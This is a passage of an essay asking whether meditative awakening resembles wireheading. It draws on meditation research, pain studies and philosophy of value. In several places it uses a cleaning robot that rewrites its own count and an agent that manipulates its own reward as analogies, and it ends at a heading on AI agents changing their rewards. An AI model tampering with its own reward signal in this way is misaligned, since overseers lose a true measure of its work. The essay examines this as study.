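Sotala's argument assumes that people can lose craving and keep their other motives. One commenter doubted that the two are separate. He argued that because we weigh the unpleasantness of the dentist against the attraction of healthy teeth, both must be the same sort of motive. Craving would then be an ordinary motive that has grown so strong that it interferes with clear thinking. He suggested that people are motivated in proportion to the reward they expect, and that they are most confident in expecting what they have experienced directly. For example, a dental patient may remember the drill but have only read about what happens to untreated teeth.

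If the commenter is right, awakening might weaken every motive at once, including the ones a person would want to keep. Sotala accepted that craving might differ from his other motives only in degree. They felt different in kind to him, but he didn't consider this strong evidence about the brain, because a large enough difference of degree can feel like a difference of kind. He had wondered whether craving matched "model-free" learning, in which the brain repeats whatever brought reward before, and his other motives matched "model-based" learning, in which it works out consequences. But he quoted a passage on a 2011 brain-imaging study by Daw and colleagues, who found signs of both kinds of learning in the same brain areas, so that distinction may not be sharp either.

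In a later thread, a commenter whom people consult about their inner conflicts objected that Sotala was adding needless steps. He said an urge to argue with a stranger online already contains both the itch and the wish to scratch it, without a separate craving to be rid of the urge. Sotala replied that if this were true, nobody could have an urge without feeling a need to act on it, yet he and other meditators had. The commenter conceded that this can happen, but in his experience only while he kept paying attention. That would be a useful skill, but it isn't the lasting change that people mean by awakening.

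A third commenter observed that people can want things without enjoying them. Sotala answered that craving aims at what a person *expects* to feel good, and that expectation can be out of date. Another reader added that an addict may crave relief from the discomfort of going without. Both replies help explain the case of the woman who came to hate her electrode, but they weaken the comparison with wireheading. If craving can persist when nothing feels better, some of it is simply compulsion and doesn't raise the reading.

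### Ignoring the alarm

Sotala raised the most serious difficulty with his own view. Unpleasantness may be an imperfect measure, but it still carries information, and people normally see a doctor without much thought because they want to escape it. Someone who weakens that urge and puts nothing in its place may avoid the mistake Goodhart's law describes, optimizing the measure too hard, but makes the opposite mistake of ignoring it. Sotala wrote that expert meditators had sometimes ignored extreme pain that should have made them seek medical help. A reader who asked for examples knew of only one, an anecdote in a book by Li-Anne Tang about an incident involving the meditation teacher Culadasa a year before he died.

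In his own practice, Sotala checks that pain is safe to ignore before he disregards it. He learned to stop minding the pain of a monthly back massage, and when a wasp stung him, he let the pain be once he had decided that he probably wouldn't have an allergic reaction. Pain that surprises him, or that he isn't sure he can safely ignore, is as unpleasant as ever. But he doesn't claim to be awakened, and in a draft for a later post he warned that people far along the path may lose interest in checking. Someone who became irrationally depressed might accept it and never use their skills to find out why.

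Steven Byrnes explains how a meditator could become less anxious without losing touch with the facts. He says most people picture an inner agent who wants things, makes decisions and owns the body. He thinks that no such agent exists and that people with PNSE have dropped it from their model of themselves, though they still make decisions. He compares an outsider's confusion about this to that of Julius Caesar, who, if told that Jupiter doesn't make lightning, would think this meant there was no lightning.

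Suppose a man gets an email from a friend saying she has news about her health. He feels a jolt of anxiety, which makes him think of serious illness, and that thought leads his brain to expect more anxiety and so to keep it going. If he learns that she is fine, this loop breaks. A second loop starts when he notices that he is anxious. He pictures the noticing as something his inner agent does, and the same agent owns his churning stomach, so noticing the anxiety brings the stomach back to mind and makes him more anxious. Without an inner agent, awareness of the anxiety has no special connection to the stomach. The extra anxiety dies down, and he worries only about his friend.

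Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Let *e* be the anxiety that an event causes directly, and suppose that each unit of total anxiety *A* adds a further *k* units of anxiety about being anxious:

*A* = *e* + *kA*, so *A* = *e*/(1 − *k*)

If the email causes 2 units and *k* is 0.75, the total is 8. Without the loop, *k* is 0 and the total is 2. An event twice as bad would produce 16 with the loop and 4 without it. The total doubles either way, so a person without the loop hasn't wireheaded in the way a robot with a jammed counter has. But if it takes 3 units to interrupt his dinner, he will finish eating before he answers the email, which he wouldn't have done with the loop.

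Byrnes thinks that such interruptions are useful. He divides an aversive reaction into negative valence and involuntary attention. The idea of shredding one's life savings has negative valence but is easy to dismiss. A school bell that ends a dull lesson seizes attention without being unpleasant. Pain and anxiety have both components, and Byrnes suspects that evolution added the involuntary attention to make up for a flaw in the brain. People dislike thinking about their problems, so they would otherwise tend to ignore them instead of solving them.

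This flaw keeps Sotala's patient away from the dentist. Sotala and Byrnes agree that people flinch from unpleasant thoughts, but in Sotala's example the patient avoids the thought because the drill is unpleasant, while in Byrnes's account the unpleasant toothache keeps bringing it back. Awakening might weaken both effects. A patient who no longer flinches from the drill or feels nagged by the tooth will go if he happens to think of it, but he may need a written reminder, like the lists that Martin's forgetful participants put up all over their homes.

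Too much anxiety also gets in the way, as when someone is too anxious to get out of bed. Byrnes mentions the therapist David Burns, who asks anxious patients how much anxiety they want and often hears an answer above zero. Byrnes himself has a faint worry that a reader will spot a false sentence, and he thinks it makes him more productive. He concludes that losing self-reflective anxiety could be good or bad, depending on the person. He offers his explanation of that loss as a low-confidence guess.

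### What experienced meditators feel when it hurts

Pain is an easier alarm to test than worry, because researchers can apply a known amount of heat and ask how it feels. *Mindfulness, cognition, and long-term meditators*, a review, explains that the somatosensory cortex, the thalamus and the back of the insula handle the sensory side of pain (its location and character), while the front of the insula and the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex handle the emotional side (how much it matters). If meditators changed only their response to pain, they should rate a burn just as intense as other people do but mind it less.

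A group of Zen practitioners didn't quite fit this pattern. *The neural mechanisms of mindfulness-based pain relief* describes Grant and Rainville's finding that these practitioners needed significantly more heat than people of the same age to report the same level of pain. Their reading itself seems to have been lower. But they may have been less sensitive before they took up Zen, since people who can't bear the pain of long sitting may give up.

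In 2011 Grant and colleagues scanned an overlapping group while applying painful heat. In the practitioners, brain regions that register harmful heat were less closely coupled with the prefrontal and anterior cingulate regions that appraise it. Practitioners with weaker coupling also tolerated more pain. This looks like a change in how sensation leads to evaluation. It fits Sotala's idea that people can feel pain without resisting it, but it could also mean that pain no longer reaches the brain regions that should evaluate it as a warning.

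In 2013, Lutz and colleagues got a result closer to the expected pattern. *Mechanism of Action of Mindfulness-Based Interventions for Pain Relief*, a systematic review, reports that they applied heat of up to 49°C to the left wrists of 14 long-term meditators and 14 people with no meditation experience. The two groups rated the pain as equally intense, but the meditators found it less unpleasant. During the pain, the meditators had more activity in the salience network, a set of brain regions involved in detecting what deserves attention. Before the pain, they had less activity in parts of that network, including the front of the left insula. This reduction was greater in people who had meditated more over their lives, with a correlation of −0.63.

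The meditators therefore seemed to dread the burn less beforehand, but their brains reacted strongly to it. This supports Sotala's view, because it suggests that they turned towards the pain instead of away from it. It is also reassuring on Byrnes's account, since attention to trouble is the part of aversion that he wants to keep. But outside the laboratory, dread often leads people to avoid injuries. In the laboratory it serves no purpose, because the heat is coming anyway and does no lasting harm.

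Other studies support the distinction between pain's intensity and its unpleasantness. *Mind-body practices, interoception and pain*, a scoping review, includes a 2021 study by Zorn and colleagues in which Buddhist practitioners who meditated during the pain found it less unpleasant than novices did, with no significant difference in intensity. Across both groups, people who could see their thoughts as mere thoughts found the pain less unpleasant, and this ability was the strongest predictor of unpleasantness that the researchers highlighted. The practitioners also said they were more aware of their bodies, but such claims should be treated with caution, since Martin's retired doctor didn't notice his own stress.

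The review also describes a 2010 EEG study in which Brown and colleagues recorded people as they waited for pain. More activity in the medial prefrontal and nearby cingulate cortex was associated with less unpleasant pain afterwards in meditators, but with more unpleasant pain in people who didn't meditate. The review interprets this as the difference between accepting a coming pain and bracing against a threat. Meditators also showed weaker responses in two pain-related regions during the pain, but this difference disappeared once the researchers corrected for the activity beforehand. Some of the apparent change in how meditators feel pain may therefore come from a change in how they anticipate it.

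None of these results can separate valence from craving. Sotala described the shower as intensely cold and strongly negative, but it didn't bother him. If a researcher had asked him to rate its unpleasantness from 0 to 10, he could have said 9 because the valence was strong, or 1 because he didn't mind. A low rating might come from a weakened evaluation or from a weakened urge to escape, and only the first would make the reading too favourable. Researchers would need to ask about valence and craving separately, and then see whether people still move their hands away from something harmful.

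### Pain that doesn't matter

Pain asymbolia is a neurological condition in which pain no longer feels bad. People with it feel that something is damaging their bodies and may describe it as painful, but say that it doesn't matter or doesn't seem to be happening to them. Gerrans (2020), in *Pain Asymbolia as Depersonalization for Pain Experience*, explains this as a failure in how the brain models the self. Normally, the front of the insula helps turn a signal of bodily damage into a feeling that one's own prospects have got worse. He argues that this region is underactive in asymbolia, so the patient expects to be distressed, isn't, and concludes that the pain must not be hers.

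This sounds uncomfortably like some descriptions of awakening. Sotala had no sense of an observer during his shower, and Byrnes thinks people with PNSE no longer feel a special tie between awareness and their bodies. Buddhists might say awakened people have seen through a self that was never there, while a neurologist would say the asymbolic patient has lost something she needs. A report that pain "isn't mine" fits either description.

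The brain scans do show a difference. Gerrans expects less activity in the front of the insula in asymbolia, and the expert meditators whom Lutz and colleagues studied had more activity there during pain. But the meditators had less beforehand, and Roger, a patient with damage to this part of the brain, shows why that might matter. Gerrans reports that Roger reacts against a painful stimulus each time it comes but can't learn to fear it, apparently because he doesn't expect the next one to feel bad.

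Roger isn't a typical case of asymbolia, and other researchers dispute Gerrans's reading of patients like him because these patients seem to have kept many of their emotional responses. He is still a helpful contrast, because researchers could test whether meditators learn from pain. If awakened people learn to avoid a painful shock as quickly as anyone else, they have kept the most important use of the alarm. Their calm reactions to each shock shouldn't reassure anybody if they learn as poorly as Roger does.

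People who take a low dose of an opioid often say that the pain is still there but no longer matters, which Gerrans calls a mild form of asymbolia. He notes that the front of the insula responds to lower doses than the back does. He suggests that opioids exploit a natural mechanism that quiets distress when an animal can't spare the resources to heal, so that it can attend to something more urgent. If he is right, animals are sometimes better off ignoring pain. Quieting the distress makes sense when nothing can be done about the injury, which is also when Sotala recommends letting the pain be. But an opioid quiets distress whether or not the person has checked that nothing can be done.

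### Motivation and guilt

Less distress might also mean less reason to get things done. In a series of experiments reported in 2018, Hafenbrack and Vohs had people listen to a short mindfulness recording or do something else, then gave them a task. Those who had meditated were less motivated to do the task but did it just as well. The researchers found that meditation reduced motivation by making people calmer and less focused on the future, but it also helped them put their worries aside and concentrate. These results only partly support critics who expect meditators to become idle.

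Other researchers have found no loss of motivation. *A meta-analysis of the association between mindfulness and motivation* combined 34 studies. In the 27 that measured people without training them, more mindful people were moderately more motivated overall. In the experiments, training raised motivation slightly. In *No Effects of a Brief Mindfulness Intervention on Controlled Motivation and Amotivation*, Oberleiter, Wainig and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 91 people to a guided meditation or a control recording and asked them about a personal goal before and after. The meditation didn't change how pressured people felt to pursue the goal or how pointless pursuing it seemed to them.

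Part of the disagreement may come from what researchers compared meditation with. In an experiment in *Mindfulness Enhances Episodic Memory Performance*, people were 0.84 standard deviations more motivated after a mindfulness exercise than after a distracting one. Compared with people who had done no exercise, the difference was 0.61 standard deviations and not statistically significant. The type of task may also matter, since somebody might lose interest in tedious work assigned by a researcher and still care about a goal he chose himself, which is roughly what Sotala would predict.

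Guilt is a better test of his view, because it is an unpleasant feeling that is supposed to benefit somebody else. In eight experiments with more than 1,400 people, published in 2022, Hafenbrack, LaPalme and Solal found that a short meditation on the breath made people feel less guilty, and that people who had wronged someone were then less inclined to make amends. A meditation on goodwill towards others led to more amends than the breath meditation did.

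On Sotala's view, someone who has broken a promise should be freer to act on his values if he has no craving. In the experiments, calmer people did less for those they had wronged, so either their values motivated them less than guilt did or they had stopped thinking about the harm. Guilty people may also offer too much, so some of the reduction may have been an improvement, though a person still waiting for an apology would probably disagree. The better result for goodwill supports Sotala's point that meditation needs moral training alongside it.

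All of these experiments tested people after minutes or weeks of practice. A beginner who has just meditated on his breath for fifteen minutes may be relaxed or a little sleepy, but neither state is awakening. In the dispute over Sotala's series, one commenter said that conscientiousness changes less with meditation than any other major personality trait, and guessed that meditators push themselves less but also suffer less from work, so the two effects cancel out. Sotala thought this sounded about right for himself, though he added that he might otherwise have burned out.

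The evidence from people with longer practice is more worrying. In 2017 Lindahl and colleagues published interviews with 60 Western Buddhist meditators about difficulties they had met. Some said their emotions had gone flat, and some had lost interest in things they used to enjoy or work for. The researchers recruited people who had had difficulties, so the interviews can't show how common these effects are, but they do show that meditation can reduce feeling in ways meditators themselves experience as a loss. Sotala's theory doesn't predict that, because a person who had lost only craving should still find some things pleasant and worth doing.

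Sotala also mentioned a man who had reached stream entry, traditionally the first major stage of awakening. His first thought afterwards was that he didn't know how he would ever decide what to do next. He sat still until he was tired, then went to bed. The reader who had pressed Sotala about values said the man then did nothing for several years and didn't feel particularly bad about it. Sotala replied that the man eventually found new motives and was keeping very busy. He may have spent the idle years resting between old motives and new ones, or things he cared about may have gone wrong in that time without him feeling that anything was wrong.

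## What separates changing one's evaluations from corrupting them

Whether the man who did nothing for years after stream entry lost anything depends on what his feelings were for. Feelings may exist to keep people alive and reproducing, to serve a person's own aims, or to make people useful to those who rely on them, and the verdict on awakening changes depending on the purpose.

### Whose target counts

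In *Wireheading Done Right*, Andrés Gómez Emilsson says that evolution gave animals pleasure and pain because these feelings motivate them so strongly. If survival and reproduction are the target, a celibate monk's contentment is clearly wireheading, but so is the contentment of a couple who use contraception, which hardly anyone would accept. Unlike a robot's designers, evolution has no wishes to disappoint. One LessWrong commenter distinguished the evolutionary function of happiness from the purpose people assign to it.

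The mood system that evolved in humans is not a very good gauge of their circumstances. Gómez Emilsson describes the "hedonic treadmill", people's tendency to drift back to a personal set-point of mood after good or bad events. If he is right, ordinary happiness reflects changes in a person's circumstances for a while and then mostly stops. So it isn't strange that a meditator's well-being bears little relation to his income or health over ten years, since the same is true of his neighbours, but it would be stranger if his mood didn't dip in the week his sister died.

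The person's own aims are a better standard, but by that standard the same change can succeed for one person and fail for another. deluks917 wants to help prevent a disaster caused by AI, so a calm that ended his efforts would be a failure for him. The same calm could give a monk who wants only to stop suffering everything he wanted.

People who depend on a meditator may judge him differently. The retired doctor's girlfriend presumably wanted him to eat and sleep. A father who feels no alarm at his baby's fever may do harm that a hermit with the same temperament could not. But dependants can ask for too much. A family that relies on an anxious daughter to say yes to everything will resent her new calm, but their resentment doesn't mean she has corrupted her feelings.

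It seems best to judge whether a change is *wireheading* by the person's own aims, and to count the needs of dependants when asking whether anyone ought to make it. These two standards usually agree, since most parents want their children to be well. But awakening can change a person's aims, which raises the question of whether to judge the change by the old aims or the new ones. People have proposed several tests for deciding this.

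### Learning something or keeping it out

Under the truth test, a change in someone's feelings is sound if it came from learning and corrupt if it came from blocking information. For example, a child who is afraid of a monster under her bed may calm down by looking under it or by pulling the blanket over her head, but she learns whether a monster is there only if she looks.

Awakening fails this test if the reader who accused enlightened people of deluding themselves was right. He had heard several gurus teach that existence is benevolent, and he didn't see how anyone could believe that about a world where people can be tortured for decades.

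Sotala answered that none of his teachers claimed this, or claimed that anyone could get through prolonged torture without suffering. He then argued that no delusion is necessary, because the brain computes well-being from its interpretations of the world. In his view, people falsely assume that they can't be happy unless certain outside conditions hold. Someone who sees that this is false can be happy while believing that the world is in a terrible state, and can still want to change it.

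Sotala added that "good" and "bad" are also labels the mind applies. People who see this deeply may stop suffering over the world's badness. Teachers who lack the vocabulary to explain this may say that the world is good, because no longer suffering over its badness feels like experiencing it as good.

His argument shows that a happy person need not be deluded, but it doesn't show that the person hasn't wireheaded, because learning a truth about how a measure works can be the first step in tampering with it. Suppose the cleaning robot inspects its code and learns that its count doesn't have to depend on the rooms. This is true, and the robot needs to know it to rewrite its measure.

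Sotala can reply that the meditator has two readings, his judgment of the world and his happiness, where the robot has only one. If he still judges the world accurately and acts on that judgment, he can let his happiness vary independently of it without falsifying anything. This is a good reply, but it assumes the two readings are separate in practice, and the retired doctor is some evidence that they aren't always.

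A meditator's report that he has seen the truth does not settle whether his evaluations have been corrupted. Byrnes observes that nearly everyone believes their intuitive picture of themselves is accurate, including people who have changed it several times and were sure each time. He thinks people with PNSE are right that there is no inner agent, but that they tend to pick up new errors. His example is Loch Kelly, a meditation teacher who writes of an infinite and invisible source of life.

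Some changes that look healthy also fail the truth test. A patient whose depression lifts after two months on a drug hasn't learned anything from the tablets. But if the illness had made everything look hopeless, she may now judge her prospects more accurately because her ability to evaluate them has recovered.

### Approval before and after

Under another test, a change is sound if the person would approve of it beforehand, knowing what it involves, and still approves afterward. This test respects her authority over her own life, and it explains why slipping a drug into someone's coffee is wrong even if the drug makes them happy.

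People who have awakened mostly approve of the change, and Byrnes links to a comment about preferring one day with PNSE to decades without it. His paperclip example shows that such approval proves little. If he were brainwashed into valuing paperclips, he would look back in horror at how close he had come to a life without them. His approval would come from the values that the brainwashing installed, so it couldn't show that those values were good. Byrnes concludes only that somebody has to find out by other means whether awakening is brainwashing.

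Asking whether the person approves of the change beforehand avoids this problem but, like the realistic robot, favours whatever values are already in place. A severely depressed man, for example, may see no point in treatment. Byrnes turns down PNSE because he is content and productive and doesn't want to alter his mind irreversibly before he retires. That is a sensible reason for him, but it is weak evidence about whether the change would be good for someone miserable.

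The LessWrong writer lsusr's account in *Awakening* suggests a better way to use approval. He first reached a temporary Zen state called *mushin*, in which his inner dialogue went quiet and he felt sad without suffering from it. He decided it was a better way to exist. He returned to normal after a few days without meditation, and over the following months he went in and out of the state. So he could compare the two states while he still had his ordinary desires, which a committed paperclip maximizer can't do. The change he describes as being as permanent as learning to read came only later.

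A trial of this kind can still mislead. Cocaine also wears off, and many people who have tried it want more. lsusr didn't rush back to *mushin*, and he kept meditating about as much as before, which makes his judgment look less like an addict's. But he learned nothing from the trial about what came afterwards. In April 2022, after a trip on which he missed a lot of sleep, he had a psychotic break. An ambulance took him to hospital in a straitjacket, and on the ward he believed the staff were evil aliens.

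He is glad of the awakening and regrets the psychosis, so approval can at least distinguish parts of the same path. Approval is less helpful to someone still partway along it. The meditation teacher Daniel Ingram warns of a "Dark Night", a lasting misery that practice can cause, and says it is better not to start, but better to finish once you have. A person in that state might disapprove both of having started and of stopping.

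### The fox and the Buddhist

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fox in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, his term for preferences that people unintentionally adjust to what they can get. The fox no longer wants the grapes, so he isn't frustrated. But he thinks they are sour only because he is sure he can't have them. Elster argued that we can't justify keeping the grapes from him by saying he doesn't want them.

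Elster contrasted this with character planning, in which people shape their own desires deliberately. A Buddhist or a Stoic may want desires that fit the world, and then train himself to have them. The fox's desires change without his intending or noticing it. On the history test, then, a change is sound if the person made it openly and for reasons, and corrupt if it depended on a cause that the person couldn't see.

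One way to apply the test is to point out what may have caused the change. Suppose a woman loses interest in promotion soon after her firm promotes someone else, and a friend mentions the timing. If her indifference depends on not noticing why it arose, she may start to want the job again. If she has thought about what she would have to give up for the job and trained herself to care less, the remark shouldn't change much. This check also matters to other people, because an employer with contented staff may feel no need to treat them better.

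lsusr's history shows how hard it can be to classify a real case. Before he took up meditation, he had put six years into a start-up that failed, lost most of his friends and moved into a basement with mice. He writes that a person is free to do anything only after losing everything. A fox might say much the same after losing the grapes. However, he went looking for a way to alter his mind, read several books and chose among traditions, which is character planning. Both descriptions may be partly true. Many people come to meditation because life has disappointed them, and that alone doesn't show that their later calm is sour grapes.

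Elster thought character planning had limits. In the *Preface and acknowledgements* to the book, he says he had earlier been too enthusiastic about the idea that people can choose their own character. He now saw hubris in the belief that one can be master of one's own soul, and he included a chapter on states that are essentially by-products, which people can't reach by aiming at them. Falling asleep is a familiar example. Byrnes describes a similar problem in awakening. A meditator who tries hard to get rid of his sense of an inner agent strengthens it, because he keeps picturing that agent as the one who is trying.

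If awakening is partly a by-product, people plan the practice rather than the result. Some of the people Martin interviewed experienced PNSE without having practised at all. Under the history test, this would count against them, which seems too harsh, since most people didn't choose to love their children or to like their mother's cooking either.

Careful planning doesn't guarantee a sound result. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted. The customer chooses the next two years of her life from a catalogue, then floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, believing that the events she chose are really happening. Nozick thought that most people would refuse because they want to *do* certain things, be a certain kind of person, and have contact with reality. Someone who reads the whole catalogue and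 thinks for a year before climbing in has planned as openly as any Stoic, but once inside she will be wrong about nearly everything around her.

### Aims and mistakes

The function test is whether a person still pursues what she cares about and can still notice when something has gone wrong, however the change happened. Failing it is close to what makes wireheading harmful in a robot, which leaves eight rooms dirty and can no longer find out. An advantage of the test is that other people can check the result.

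lsusr did well on this test in some respects. After his first awakening, he writes, his desires were gone but his habits carried on for months, like a container ship that had run out of fuel. He later noticed that guilt about eating factory-farmed meat was disturbing his concentration, and concluded that he would have to stop. He cleared out his filthy home, and now a single cardboard box on the kitchen counter bothers him. A person who had disconnected his alarms shouldn't become more sensitive to clutter and guilt. However, the psychotic break came within the same series of changes, and for weeks or months he couldn't function normally at all.

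The result therefore depends on when the person is tested. Sotala says that constant anxiety used to drive almost everything he did. When he removed its source, he didn't know what to do with his time, because most of his habits had served to keep the anxiety away. Anyone who tested him that month would have found him less effective, although he regards the change as good. Grief also stops people from working for a while, and few would call a mourner's feelings corrupt for that reason.

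A more serious problem is that the paperclip maximizer passes the test. He pursues his aims energetically and notices immediately if the factory runs short of wire. He fails only if we judge him by his old aims. But if we always judge people by their old aims, a gangster who gives up crime also fails, because he now does much worse at what he used to want.

The ability to notice error would have to cover errors about aims as well as errors in pursuing them. The reader who had pressed Sotala about values said his basic fear was that meditation might take away the desire to become better. Sotala accepted that it might. He thought a person with less craving would cling less to values that needed revising, but might also lose the cravings that had prompted the revision. He felt that meditation had made change easier for him. A longtime friend would be better able to judge this than the meditator.

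### If the self isn't there

Buddhists say that awakened people have learned something about the self, and many human values refer to a self. If the self doesn't exist in the way people assume, it isn't obvious what those values require.

Peter de Blanc described this problem for machines in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent's ontology is its model of what the world contains, and its goal may refer to things in that model. Suppose a program that learned classical physics has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model that has no atoms as basic objects, its goal no longer refers to anything definite. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, and the agent can't plan until it has translated its goal into the terms of the new model.

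His own example is simpler. An agent believes that it is in a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five. De Blanc's method looks for a translation φ that gives, for each position *s* in the new model, the probability that it corresponds to each position *t* in the old one. The new utility function is then

*U*₁(*s*) = Σ φ(*t* | *s*) *U*₀(*t*)

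where the sum runs over the old positions. To find φ, a program searches for translations that let each model imitate the other as closely as possible. The agent should be able to convert its position into the old model, take a step there, convert back, and get nearly the same prediction as the new model gives directly. It should also expect to see the same things.

In the best of ten runs, the new right-hand end corresponded to the old one with near certainty, so the agent should stand there, as most people would expect. The new middle position matched the old second position with a probability of 0.503 and the old third position with a probability of 0.496. If the agent's goal had been to stand in the second position, the new second position would be worth 1 and the middle one about 0.5. Nothing in the corridor determines whether standing in the middle really counts as half a success. De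 Blanc says that the method is improvised and too slow for large models.

Wei Dai applied the idea to people in *ontological crisis in humans*, a LessWrong post. He imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. A prankster upgrades its model of the world to particle physics, and the robot crashes because its goal is defined in terms of coins, which are not in the new model. Wei Dai thinks human values are in a similar position. In everyday life, people divide the world into themselves, other people and mere matter. Someone can be selfish by giving special treatment to whatever carries the label "self", but physics has no such label.

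People mostly avoid crashing, he says, by keeping their everyday model and using physics only when they need it. Buddhist practice deliberately challenges the everyday model. Suppose a woman of forty saves for her old age because she cares about herself, and then becomes convinced that there is no lasting self. She might decide that she had always cared about whoever would inherit her memories and character, and keep saving. She might decide that the future old woman is no more "her" than anyone else is, and give the money to people who need it now. Or she might find that she has no reason to do anything with the money.

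All three responses fit what she has learned. The discovery doesn't determine which one she should choose, so the change in her values isn't just learning. It isn't tampering in the simple sense either, because she can't keep applying the old value unchanged. De Blanc's approach would favour the first response, which disturbs her other expectations and plans the least. Wei Dai warns that there may be no principled translation, and that nihilism could be a reasonable reaction.

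The severity of the crisis depends on what the Buddhist denies. One commenter on Wei Dai's post explained that Buddhism rejects only an *unchanging* self and accepts a continuous stream of mental events. Byrnes describes a larger change, in which awareness no longer seems to belong to one's own body any more than to the couch. Another commenter joked that a murderer who denied that his victims and his hands had ever existed would still go to prison.

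Sotala thinks values survive awakening because they never came from the self. He cites a patient whose doctors had cut the connection between the halves of his brain. They showed a chicken claw to the left half, which controls speech, and a snowed-in house to the right half. His left hand, which the right half controls, pointed to a picture of a shovel. When a doctor asked him why, he said you need a shovel to clean out a chicken shed. One part of the brain had made the choice, and another had invented a self who made it for a different reason. Sotala infers that people who stop believing in this invented self still have the valuations that were guiding them. His critic objected that a damaged brain may not show how a healthy one works, and Sotala agreed that such cases aren't conclusive.

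Meditators can also badly misinterpret their insights. lsusr blames his breakdown on combining what he calls rationalist and Buddhist insights, which led him to confuse physical reality with conscious experience. A meditator who learns that his mind constructs his sense of time or death would make the same mistake if he concluded that traffic can't kill him.

De Blanc notes that defining an agent's goal by its own perceptions would avoid such crises, because those stay the same whatever the agent comes to believe about the world. He rejects this because designers care about the world, and an agent with such a goal may manipulate its own reward. The same trade-off may apply to people. One LessWrong writer suspects that people's core values are feelings, such as feeling loved, safe or competent, and that most crises leave these untouched. Someone with such values would have little to fear from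 the doctrine of no-self but would also have a strong reason to wirehead.

### The tests applied

The table applies the four tests to cases from the dispute. "Before" and "after" refer to the person's approval. Some answers are guesses about typical cases and may not hold for a particular patient or meditator.

| Case | Truth: did it come from learning? | Endorsement | History: did the person choose it openly? | Function: are aims and error-noticing intact? |
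|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrode that the patient can't leave alone | No | Before: yes, for pain. After: torn | Chose the treatment, not the compulsion | No |
| Experience machine | No | Before: yes, if she enters. After: she doesn't know she is in it | Yes | No |
| Sour grapes | No | Before: no. After: yes | No | Mostly |
| Recovery from grief | Partly | Before: often no. After: usually yes | No | Yes |
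| Antidepressant that works | No, but it may remove a distortion | Before and after: usually yes | Yes | Usually better |
| Brainwashing into loving paperclips | No | Before: no. After: yes | No | Only for paperclips |
| Awakening, health looked after | Perhaps | Before: varies. After: usually yes | Usually | Yes |
| Awakening, health neglected | Doubtful | Before: varies. After: usually yes | Usually | No |

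Recovery from grief is the best check on the tests, because almost nobody thinks it is a corruption. A widow in her first week may be appalled to think that in two years she will enjoy a party. She doesn't choose to recover, and she may learn little from it except that she can live alone. Her recovery therefore does poorly on endorsement beforehand and on history, but it does well on function, because she still knows that her husband is dead, still misses him on some days, and would grieve again if she lost someone else.

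The two kinds of awakening differ mainly in function. The meditators may have read the same books and done the same practice, and may be equally glad of it, but only one notices that he isn't sleeping. Function is therefore the most useful test for awakening, but it isn't enough on its own, because sour grapes nearly passes it, and so does brainwashing if function is judged by the person's new aims.

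Truth and function work better as a combined test. A change looks like corruption if it would prevent the person from finding out that it was a mistake. The woman in the experience machine can't find this out. The paperclip maximizer can discover that it has run out of wire, but nothing could persuade it that paperclips don't matter. A patient on an antidepressant can usually tell her doctor that it has dulled her, and stop taking it. A meditator passes if he can still take seriously a partner who tells him he looks ill, though many people who have never meditated would do badly on this test too.

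### Happiness as the target

All this assumes that wireheading is bad. Gómez Emilsson thinks that people dismiss it too quickly, partly because rejecting hedonism makes them look sophisticated. He holds that real value lies in how good or bad experiences feel. If so, felt happiness is both the reading and the target, and a person who raises it directly hasn't cheated. People couldn't wirehead in the sense that robots can, because the reading couldn't go up without the target getting better.

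Gómez Emilsson still thinks most methods of wireheading are terrible. Drugs bring tolerance and withdrawal. SSRI antidepressants can prevent some bad feelings but, he says, often blunt good ones too. Electrodes seem to avoid tolerance, but some people who have them neglect everything else to press the button. He says people feel compelled to press it when they are suffering and can leave it alone when they already feel good. If he is right, a person with little craving would be unusually safe with an electrode.

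Stimulants pose an additional danger because they reinforce whatever a person happens to be doing. He describes people on methamphetamine who repeat one enjoyable task for tens of hours. They may also identify only with their present self, so that saving for a pension in 2059 makes no sense to them. Like the woman who gives up saving because there is no lasting self, they have changed what "me" refers to without learning anything.

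He proposes rearranging the reward system so that nobody gets stuck. Experiencing one kind of happiness would temporarily weaken it and make another kind easier to reach. In his example, two genetically engineered friends are energetic and sociable in the morning, creative and mystical in the afternoon, and deeply relaxed at night. They are always happy, but they keep an accurate picture of their surroundings, continue to learn and can leave any state of mind. He expects this to take billions of dollars and a lot of research.

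*Wirehead Hedonism* similarly argues that the image of a rat pressing a lever has misled people about engineered well-being, which "needn't be squalid or self-centred" or resemble the shallow contentment of *Brave New World*.

Gómez Emilsson counts meditation and prayer among the ways people try to wirehead themselves. He considers them far healthier than heroin, though they can leave people with bizarre beliefs. He studied hundreds of thousands of social network users who recorded their moods by choosing from 176 words. People who chose "blessed", "blissful" or "loved" tended to stay in a good mood for longer than he expected, and when they gave religious or spiritual reasons, their good moods lasted longer than most. The data can't show that spiritual practice was the cause, since cheerful people may be more likely to feel blessed. He doubts that spiritual practice would work for everyone.

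One answer to him is that his design implicitly accepts the function test. If only happiness matters, it isn't clear why his engineered friends should keep an accurate picture of the world. His reason is mostly competition. He fears "pure replicators", beings who don't care how anyone feels and only try to survive and multiply, and he thinks happy people who can't earn a living will lose out to them. He therefore values accuracy mainly as a means of competing, whereas people who share Nozick's objection would want it even without competitors.

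A hedonist can reply that people refuse the experience machine only because they are attached to the life they have. If a woman learned that she had been in the machine all along, and that her husband and children were part of the programme, she might well choose to stay. This weakens Nozick's argument, since a strong preference for reality should make her leave. But she might stay out of love for the people she knows, which isn't the same as wanting pleasure.

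Hedonism also doesn't justify a wirehead in neglecting other people. If happiness is what matters, a neglected child's misery counts as much as her father's bliss, and a hedonist should tell the father to disconnect the electrode and feed her. A consistent hedonist ought to share Jacob's complaint that a meditator's calm relieves only the meditator.

It is unclear whether a hedonist should recommend awakening. Martin's participants in Location 4 preferred it to the joy and love they no longer felt. If felt pleasure is what matters, their lives had got worse without their noticing. A hedonist could avoid this conclusion by saying that the absence of suffering is itself a very good feeling, but reports from people who feel hardly anything give that claim little support.

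## What follows for AI agents that can change their own rewards

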